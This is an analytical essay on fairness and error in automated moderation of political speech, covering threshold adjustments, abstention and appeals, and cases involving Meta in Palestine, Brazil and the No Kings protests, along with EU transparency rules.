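With a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, the false positive rate is 2% for A and 10% for B. Raising B's threshold to 0.9 lowers its rate to 2%, but the platform catches only 60 of B's violations instead of 88. The platform could instead use 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, which makes both rates 5%. That catches 168 violations in total, the same as the single threshold, but flags 50 of A's acceptable posts instead of 20.

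Neither choice equalizes the false negative rates. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, the platform misses 20% of A's violations and 40% of B's. Equalized odds requires both the false positive and false negative rates to match, and the classifier separates B's posts too poorly to match its results on A, so the platform would have to do worse on A. If it kept B's threshold at 0.9, it could randomly drop a quarter of its flags on A's posts and randomly flag about one in 200 of A's other posts. Hardt and colleagues' method allows this randomness, but few users would accept losing a post at random. For moderation, it makes more sense to equalize only the false positive rates.

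Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores to estimate how much of a lender's maximum profit would remain if error rates were equalized across racial groups. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the profit. Equalizing only the refusal rate among people who would repay kept 92.8%, and equalizing both error rates kept 80.2%. In moderation, the equivalent of refusing a loan to someone who would repay it is removing an acceptable post.

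More complicated corrections may not do any better than group thresholds. For *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models, mostly on census data. Setting group thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other correction they tested. They did not test text classifiers. They suggest thresholds worked because scores for this kind of data are close to the best possible, which may not be true of scores for political posts.

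### Treating speakers differently by their politics

To use these thresholds, a platform has to infer each writer's politics and hold writers to different standards. If the threshold is 0.7 for writers with view A and 0.9 for writers with view B, a post that scores 0.8 comes down if its writer holds view A but stays up if its writer holds view B. The writer with view A could fairly call this political discrimination. People could also pose as supporters of B to get the more lenient threshold.

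Defenders can reply that the single threshold already treats the two sides differently, because it wrongly flags five times as many of B's acceptable posts. Hardt and colleagues also argue that their method moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to build a better classifier. That argument works well for a lender, who loses money on bad loans, but less well for a platform, because much of the harm from the 28 extra violations falls on the people they attack.

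Another reply is that a system can treat groups differently even when no one programs it to. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that group-specific thresholds give the best trade-offs between fairness and performance for a wide range of fairness measures. It also gives an example of a training method that adopts such thresholds without access to group membership. The objection to different treatment therefore also applies to some corrections made during training.

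Inferring politics also produces mistakes. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, prove that an adjustment based on partly wrong group labels won't increase bias if two conditions hold. First, the error rates of the group labels for the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, a condition that is easy to meet. Second, among posts with the same true label and the same true group, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the classifier's decisions.

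That second condition would probably fail if a program inferred an author's politics from the post itself, because the same angry phrase could lead the program to assign the author to view B and the classifier to flag the post. The adjusted system could then be more biased than the original. The proof also assumes that the platform knows each author's true group when it applies the adjustment, which is unrealistic for political views.

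A platform can avoid inferring anyone's politics if it knows what causes the errors. If B has more false positives because its supporters quote opponents more often, the platform could raise the threshold for every post that contains a quotation. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when better data is no longer an option.

### Adjusting scores for rare positions

A similar adjustment can keep a stance classifier from erasing rare positions. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, choose the label y with the highest value of

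f(y) − τ · log π(y)

Here f(y) is the model's raw score for label y, and π(y) is that label's prior, its share of the training data. The setting τ controls the strength of the adjustment, and τ = 1 subtracts the full log prior.

Suppose 70% of the training posts about a law were neutral, 25% supported it and 5% opposed it. The classifier then reads "Funny how nobody asks who pays for this law." The table uses log probabilities instead of raw probabilities, which gives the same ranking.

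| Label | Model's probability | Log probability | Log prior | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| For | 0.15 | −1.90 | −1.39 | −0.51 |
| Against | 0.25 | −1.39 | −3.00 | 1.61 |

Without the adjustment, the classifier picks "neither" and erases the post's likely criticism. With it, "against" wins easily.

This adjustment produces many false positives. If the probabilities are accurate, 25 of every 100 posts with these scores oppose the law. The adjusted classifier labels all 100 as opposing, including 60 neutral posts and 15 supportive ones. It would even label a post as opposing if the post had a 90% probability of being neutral and a 7% probability of opposing the law. Setting τ to 0.5 would leave that post neutral and still label the first one as opposing.

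Menon and colleagues show that subtracting the full log prior from accurate scores minimises the average of the error rates for each label, not the total number of errors. The adjustment therefore suits a researcher who wants to find and read dissenting posts, but it would inflate an estimate of how common dissent is.

The trade-off is much better when a position is rare only in the training data. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) explains that a developer can replace the training prior with the one expected in use. If 40% of posts in another country oppose the law, 20% support it and 40% are neutral, the probability that the example post opposes the law rises from 25% to 81%. This assumes that people with each stance write the same way in both countries.

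Both versions need accurate probabilities. If an overconfident model had given the example post 0.97 for "neither" and 0.02 for "against", even the full adjustment would have left the label as "neither". Menon and colleagues say that developers may need to correct the probabilities first.

A prompted classifier has no task-specific labelled training set from which to calculate priors. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes an alternative in which a second network adjusts a language model's stance labels to correct for the influence of sentiment and particular targets.

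### Correcting a judgement when it seems unfair

FairToT, a method from January 2026, checks at run time whether a toxicity judgement depends too much on the group named in the sentence. If so, it asks a language model to judge again. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, describe the check as follows:

1. Replace the group with a blank, as in "___ should not be allowed to live here", and ask the model for the probability that the sentence is hateful.
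2. Fill the blank with each group in turn, ask again, and subtract the score for the blank version.
3. Calculate S, the variance of these differences across groups for this sentence. Also calculate E, the variance for each group across many sentences, averaged over the groups.
4. Combine them into a risk score, R = 0.5 × min(S, 0.25)/0.25 + 0.5 × E, and correct the judgement if R is at least 0.35.

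The correction is a three-stage prompt. The model first checks that the versions differ only in the group, then judges the message while ignoring the group, and finally gives all versions probabilities within 0.02 of each other.

In the paper's example, the correction changes a sentence's scores for Black people, white people and immigrants from 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. But by the paper's formula, this sentence would almost certainly not trigger the correction. The variance of its original scores is only about 0.006, so E would have to be about 0.67 to trigger it, and the highest average E in the main results is 0.24.

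With GPT-3.5 Turbo and tweets from extremist groups, the reported average variance across groups fell from about 0.12 to about 0.00007. The prompt requires nearly equal scores and even includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to them in turn. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, so the result mostly shows that the model followed the instruction. The variance is also so uniformly small that the results seem to include only corrected sentences. If so, the trigger itself was not tested.

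E improved less reliably. In the main results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the other two datasets, it fell from between 0.125 and 0.239 to between 0.004 and 0.038. But in a separate comparison with reduced versions of the method, the full method produced an E of 0.133 and 0.187 on the same datasets, a much smaller improvement on most of the uncorrected figures.

Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and all their test sentences were hateful, so a model that scored every sentence at 0.02 would have looked perfectly fair. With a threshold of 0.8, the original scores in the paper's example would flag the attacks on Black people and immigrants, while the corrected scores would flag none of the three attacks. The method also corrects only for bias tied to groups named in the text, not to the writer's views.

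### Sending uncertain cases to people

A classifier can also abstain, leaving uncertain posts to human reviewers. The usual measure of confidence is the probability of the more likely label, and a post goes to review if this falls below a cut-off. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), researchers tuned the cut-off on clean English text to keep risk within a set limit, then used the resulting value, 0.965, in every test.

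A platform can also derive the cut-offs from the costs of each decision. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives the expected costs for a post that has probability p of being toxic:

- Leaving it up costs p times the cost of a missed violation.
- Removing it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal.
- Sending it to a reviewer has a fixed cost.

Suppose a missed violation carries a loss of 5, a wrongful removal 10 and a review 1. Expected loss is lowest when the platform leaves up posts whose probability of violation, p, is below 0.2, removes those with p above 0.9, and sends the rest to reviewers. These losses are value judgements, and a platform that cares more about wrongful removals would send more of the high-scoring posts to reviewers.

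Low confidence doesn't necessarily identify the posts that people disagree about. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments and found that its confidence was no better than chance at finding the most contested ones, with an AUC of 0.46. The uncertainty in its answers to six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, did better, with an AUC of 0.75. On a smaller sample of 435 comments, the advantage shrank to 0.61 against 0.56. Confidence was still the better guide to which automatic decisions were likely to be serious mistakes, so a platform has to decide whether it wants reviewers to settle disputes or to prevent those mistakes.

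To find contested texts, Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had GPT-5.4 Nano judge 1,000 texts in five roles, including one focused on harm and one on free expression. They treated similar reasons with opposite verdicts as a sign of a conflict over values. The method's AUC for detecting texts that divided human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for a single model's stated confidence and 0.66 for the split in the five verdicts alone. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, instead trained a second model to predict when a language model's decision needs review.

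### When abstaining widens the gap

Letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as it raises average accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and they tend to use words such as "not" as a shortcut. When BERT answered every question, its accuracy was 65% on the worst group of examples and 77% on the second worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, these figures rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. When BERT classified toxic comments, with groups based on whether a comment mentioned Christianity, accuracy for the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as it abstained more.

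Sending low-confidence posts to human reviewers can widen the gap between political sides, because shortcuts lead classifiers to make confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on one side's posts and 100 on the other's, because the second side often quotes slurs to condemn them. If 40 of the first side's errors have low confidence but only 30 of the second side's do, reviewers who correct all of these would leave 10 errors on the first side and 70 on the second. The second side would then have seven times as many errors as the first, up from twice as many.

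Jones and colleagues had better results when they first trained models to do well on the group where performance was worst. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. The training requires group labels, so a platform would still have to sort its training posts by viewpoint.

### What reviewers add

Yadav's formula assumes that the reviewer's decision is correct. If reviewers in the cost example wrongly removed 15% of acceptable posts and missed 15% of violations, review would be worthwhile only for probabilities between about 0.43 and 0.81, rather than between 0.2 and 0.9.

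Reviewers' errors can also have a political slant, as the experiments on annotators using party names suggest. Suppose a classifier would wrongly remove 15% of each side's acceptable posts among those it is uncertain about. If reviewers instead wrongly remove 5% from their own side and 20% from the other, review creates a gap between the two sides. The posts that reach reviewers are also likely to be the hardest to agree on. *The Gray Area* (2026), which studies disputes between Reddit moderators, finds that contested cases are harder for models too.

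Workload limits how many posts people can review. If 5% of a million daily posts are uncertain and each takes a minute to read, the platform needs about 104 people reading for eight hours without a break. If it employs half that number, it needs a default decision for the posts no one reads, and removing them would bring back many of the wrongful removals that review should prevent.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers as often overwhelmed and suggests that language models could summarise long threads for them. This would save time, but if the model misses the irony in a post, its summary could lead the reviewer to make the same mistake.

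### Appeals as a source of error data

Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation needs appeals and deliberation because AI can only draw on past data. When a reviewer reverses a removal on appeal, the platform also gets an example of a probable false positive, which it can use to adjust thresholds or retrain the classifier.

But appeals can reveal a wrongful removal only if the author complains. People may not appeal because they expect an unfair hearing, can't use the language of the form, or fear drawing a government's attention to their account. Suppose reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful removals that people appeal:

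| | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 200 |
| Share appealed | 40% | 10% |
| Appeals | 40 | 20 |
| Reversals | 32 | 16 |

View B has twice as many wrongful removals but half as many reversals. If the platform retrained its classifier on the reversals, it would have twice as many corrected examples from View A as from View B, so retraining could mainly help View A, which already had fewer errors.

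To estimate the errors that appeals miss, the platform has to review a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. The share of appeals that succeed isn't enough, because it is 80% for both sides in this example and would be higher for a group that appealed only the most obvious mistakes. If B has 1,000 removals and 20 appeals, and reviewers find that 37 of 200 unappealed removals were wrong, there are probably about 180 wrongful removals among the 980 that weren't appealed. Appeals also can't reveal the violations that the classifier missed, because those posts stayed up.

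## Automated moderation of political speech on large platforms

When a platform wrongly removes a political post, a text classifier may have misread it, but there are other possible causes. The platform's written policy may forbid the post, in which case a careful moderator would have removed it too. A human reviewer may have made the mistake, or the platform may have reacted to something other than the text, such as an image or how fast the account was sending requests.

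The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining a classifier won't help if it is correctly applying a bad rule. To find the cause, an investigator needs records of which system acted and under which rule, and needs people who know the rule to review the post again. Outsiders rarely get those records. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms have often refused to give details about their automated moderation or made misleading statements about it.

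### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians and their supporters complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board, a panel that reviews moderation decisions by the platforms' owner, Meta, recommended an outside investigation. Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to carry it out (Meta, 2022). BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the decisions. It also analysed Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases and the actions of human reviewers and automated systems, which outside researchers can't normally do.

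BSR found that Meta enforced its rules too heavily on Arabic posts and too lightly on Hebrew ones. It said the light enforcement in Hebrew was "largely due to the lack of a Hebrew classifier", according to a civil society statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Its systems therefore found potential violations before anyone reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, according to a passage quoted by SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group.

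The heavy enforcement in Arabic had several causes. Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* says the Arabic classifier may have had a higher error rate on the Palestinian dialect, and links the classifier's existence to Meta's policy on foreign terrorist organisations. Human review also added errors. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR as saying that Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, and reports that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the surge in posts.

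Wrongful removals also counted as strikes against a user's account, and strikes made the user's other posts less visible. As a result, a gap in error rates can lead to a larger gap in restrictions. Suppose a platform restricts accounts after two strikes, and a user writes 50 acceptable posts. With a false positive rate of 1%, the user has about a 9% chance of at least two wrongful strikes. With a rate of 3%, the chance is about 44%, roughly five times as high.

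These findings concern the language of posts rather than their viewpoint. An Arabic post condemning Hamas would have gone through the same classifier as one praising it, and might have reached the same unsuitable reviewer. But most people posting in Arabic about the conflict supported the Palestinians, so errors tied to the language would still have mainly affected that side. According to SMEX, BSR found no hard evidence that Meta intended this. Intent matters for judging the company, but the effect on users whose posts are removed is the same even if the cause was a staffing decision.

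BSR made 21 recommendations. Lawfare reports that Meta agreed to carry out ten, accepted four in part and said it was assessing whether six were feasible. It declined one, which was to fund public research into how platforms should reconcile legal duties on terrorism with their own policies. In an October 2024 letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups told Meta that its follow-up had been insufficient.

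### Hate speech and support for Palestinians

For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen asked Arab Facebook users in late May 2021 to submit posts that Facebook had deleted, and kept 448 that came with the full text and details. Most concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The largest category, 41%, was about Palestinian armed or political groups, such as Hamas, and their leaders. Another 28% was about Jews or Zionists.

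Ten Arab annotators then judged each post. They had an Arabic translation of Facebook's rules but did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had removed them. The researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and discarded the judgements of anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

| | Violates the rules | Should be removed, in the annotator's own opinion |
|---|---|---|
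| Share of all judgements saying yes | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Posts where at least 7 of 10 said yes | 33% | 16% |
| Posts where at least 7 of 10 said no | 53% | 62% |
| Posts where all 10 said no | 28% | 35% |

The annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including hatred of Jews and Israelis. For example, eight of the ten wanted to remove "God damn the Jews". They mostly disagreed with Facebook about posts supporting Palestinians or armed groups, such as a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, which none of them wanted to remove.

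This pattern points more to Facebook's policy than to its classifier. The disagreement was concentrated on topics covered by Facebook's rule against praising or supporting people involved in terrorism, whereas a classifier that was simply bad at Arabic should have produced wrongful removals on every topic. Magdy and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have treated the prayer as support for terrorism, while the annotators saw it as common decency. If so, a moderator who applied the rule strictly would also have removed the post.

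The annotators' instructions included that rule but not Meta's list of banned organisations. According to The Century Foundation, platforms have never published such lists, and usually base them heavily on terrorism designations by the United States, the European Union or the United Nations. An annotator who doesn't consider Hamas a terrorist organisation could follow the instructions and find no violation. Whether the removal was an error depends on a political judgement, as with the rival definitions of antisemitism.

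Moderation of the Arabic word "shaheed", or "martyr", is another example of a policy problem. Earlier research described automated systems that associated the word with terrorism, but Meta also had a written rule against its use, which a better classifier would not have fixed. Magdy and colleagues report that Meta lifted the ban in July 2024, except for posts that break its other rules. ECNL, a European civil society organisation, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had jointly argued that "martyr" is a disputed translation and that automated tools can't detect the differences in meaning.

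Some of the other removals do look like mistakes by an automated system. One deleted post says, in translation, "Ignorant Muslim woman means ignorant nation. Seek knowledge". It argues for educating women, but it puts an insult next to the name of a group, and hate speech classifiers that rely on this kind of cue produce false positives. Even in this case, the researchers could not see whether an algorithm or a person had removed the post.

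The study cannot be used to estimate Facebook's error rate. The participants volunteered because Facebook had deleted their posts, and 93% considered the platform highly biased. One of the researchers recruited them through a personal account with about 10,000 followers, so the sample may overrepresent people with a grievance. The study included no Hebrew posts or annotators from outside the Arab world for comparison. Magdy and colleagues acknowledge these limits and disclose that two of them sympathise with the Palestinians.

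About two thirds of the participants had appealed, which would be some 300 appeals, and 16 succeeded. Yet at least seven of ten annotators found no violation in 236 of the posts. Few appeals would succeed if the policy caused most of the disagreement, because a reviewer who applies the same rule again will usually reach the same decision. Retraining a classifier on successful appeals would not correct removals caused by the policy.

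### A leaked figure of 77%

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a July post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry (2026) write that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". They attribute this much-quoted figure to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen.

The figure comes from an internal review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa, dated December 2020. WIRED's article *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* describes the finding differently, saying that the algorithms "wrongly flag posts 77 percent of the time". An earlier EFF post also uses "flag". The difference matters because a platform can send a flagged post to a reviewer without deleting it.

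The 77% is also almost certainly the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate. If the algorithms had flagged 77% of all acceptable Arabic posts, Facebook would have been nearly unusable in Arabic. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 Arabic posts support terrorism and the classifier catches 80 of them. If 77% of its flags are wrong, it also flags about 268 acceptable posts, or less than 0.3% of the acceptable ones.

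That would still be a bad classifier for its purpose, with more than three wrong flags for every right one. But the share of wrong flags depends on how common violations are, so the 77% can't be compared directly with a figure for another language.

Human reviewers did not reliably catch the mistakes. WIRED's article also reports that the algorithms flagged a post by a user named El Sokkari and that reviewers then agreed to remove it. An internal investigation found that staff had wrongly acted against a set of his posts 90% of the time. Facebook said it had restored the posts and was considering hiring reviewers with more varied language skills.

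### The complaint over Lula's accounts

Meta now relies much more on language models to review posts. By June 2026, these models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report. Wallace (2026) summarises the report in the *Fortune* article *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. In October, the company faced accusations of political interference in Brazil and the United States.

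On October 10, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta before the country's top electoral court of using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favour his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign alleged that Meta had limited sharing of some of Lula's posts, and cited an automatic translation that turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!" The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

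The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta denied favouring either side and listed 17 measures it had taken, including human review within two hours whenever an automated system restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

Lula won the runoff on October 25. On November 10 the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, for obeying its orders late or incompletely, according to Hughes (2026), in *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*. The judges said there was no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the result, and that such a finding would need compelling evidence of intent. The same day, the Federal Police opened an investigation that will cover possible manipulation of platforms' algorithms, according to Lourenço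 (2026), in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*.

No public evidence shows that a text classifier caused the restrictions on Lula's accounts. Meta blamed unrelated technical glitches, anti-fraud measures and regulatory compliance. The translation error came from a language-processing system and reversed the comment's position, but it was not a moderation decision. "Presidiário" resembles the word for "president", so a mix-up between the two words could explain the error.

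Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation that they were technical. Such a difference is a good reason to ask for more data, but technical errors can also differ between candidates. The Polish sentiment model scored politicians differently by party even though nobody had programmed it to, and an anti-fraud system could likewise react to a habit that only one campaign has.

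Bolsonaro's counter-complaint doesn't settle the matter either, because both campaigns could have suffered errors at very different rates. To compare the rates, the court would need to know how many acceptable posts and advertisements each campaign had published, how many of these Meta restricted, and which system was responsible each time. Prosecutors said Meta had not explained, as required, how its AI tool treated content about each candidate, and the court cited the difficulty of verifying some of Meta's data as one reason for the fine.

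### The No Kings suspension

On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which was holding protests against President Trump across the United States that day. Organisers said the account disappeared for roughly 90 minutes, starting at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, and that they couldn't get back into it for several hours. Many people assumed Meta was suppressing the protests' message.

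Meta's final explanation for the No Kings Instagram suspension was suspected bot activity, not the content of the posts. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that network security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags. The tool worked at about four times the speed of a person browsing, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). Stone said that these sudden bursts of requests "resembled automated bot traffic" (Torff, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*, 2026), and he apologised for the error.

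If this explanation is right, the suspension is not evidence of bias in a text classifier, and testing Meta's classifiers on protest slogans would not have revealed the fault. It is plausible because a protest movement has reason to monitor many accounts and hashtags on its biggest day. But the only evidence for it is Meta's own statement, and Meta had given a different explanation the day before. It also doesn't explain the coalition's other complaint, that posts about No Kings and early voting were hard to find or share. Anyone with access to the logs from that day could check which system acted and whether it had suspended other accounts for the same pattern of requests.

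A security system that does not analyze the content of posts can still affect political groups unequally. Protest movements produce sudden bursts of activity, while an established party may spread its posts over weeks. A system that suspends accounts for bursts of activity would therefore suspend more protest accounts than party accounts, regardless of the protesters' politics.

Image-matching systems can also remove political speech, even when no text classifier makes an error. Once Meta adds an image to one of its matching banks, the system can remove every copy, even if adding it was a mistake. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports that, in a case involving political speech that criticised state actors, the Board asked Meta to publish the error rates of these banks for each content policy. Meta is not legally required to follow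 such recommendations.

Automated video moderation has also made errors affecting both sides of a conflict. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, automated tools removed a video that appeared to show Hamas kidnapping a woman and another that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike near a hospital in Gaza. Human moderators restored both, according to JTA's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. These cases show that overly aggressive removal can harm both sides, but two videos are too few to show whether the errors were evenly divided.

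### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta says that its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. But some of its employees told *The Guardian* for a November 25 report that the systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. They also said that staff cuts had left "skeleton teams" and made it harder for users to get mistakes corrected, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules and called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless".

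Both accounts could be true. A lower threshold alone is unlikely to explain an improvement in both figures, so the new systems probably are better on average. The average can still hide a group for which they are worse. Suppose view A is much more common than view B on a platform, and these are the errors in a test:

| | Human reviewers | AI system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on posts with view A | 900 | 750 | −17% |
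| Errors on posts with view B | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| All errors | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

The system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 20% more on posts with view B. Similarly, if most of the test posts are in English, the system could get worse in Arabic without changing the average much.

The 13% is also a relative figure. The AI systems would wrongly decide about 1.7% of cases if people got 2% wrong, and about 17% if people got 20% wrong. Meta's public statement doesn't give the underlying rates, the number of posts in each language or the share of mistakes that were wrongful removals.

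A company would normally use its own policy to decide what counts as a mistake. By that standard, removing the prayer for Ahmed Yassin might be correct, and a system that removed every such prayer would score better. The figures therefore can't show whether complaints about the policy are justified.

Meta said it applied "the same rules to every candidate" in Brazil, but a classifier can enforce the same rule less accurately on one side's posts than on the other's. Meta could support its denial of bias by publishing false positive and false negative rates for comparable posts from opposing sides.

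### What EU law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, these reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

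The law requires a breakdown by language but not by viewpoint. The language breakdown would help detect a classifier that works worse in Polish than in German, but it would have missed the gap that BSR found because Arabic and Hebrew are not official EU languages. A low error rate in Polish also wouldn't show whether the classifier was equally accurate for supporters of the government and the opposition.

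A platform's error rate also depends on how the platform calculates it. A rate based on successful appeals would have the same gaps as all appeals data, and would count most removals caused by a disputed policy as correct.

Article 17 is more useful for tracing a particular removal. It requires a platform to tell the user which law or rule it relied on and whether it used automation to detect the post or decide what to do about it. This information can help show whether a dispute is about the rule itself or how the platform interpreted the post, but it doesn't include which classifier was used or what score the post received.

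Requiring error rates by viewpoint would again raise the problem of inferring users' politics, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive information. It would be safer to sort a sample of posts by the position they express on one issue, without recording who wrote them. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks, including those to fundamental rights and elections. If the sample included posts that the platform left up, researchers could calculate both error rates for each side.
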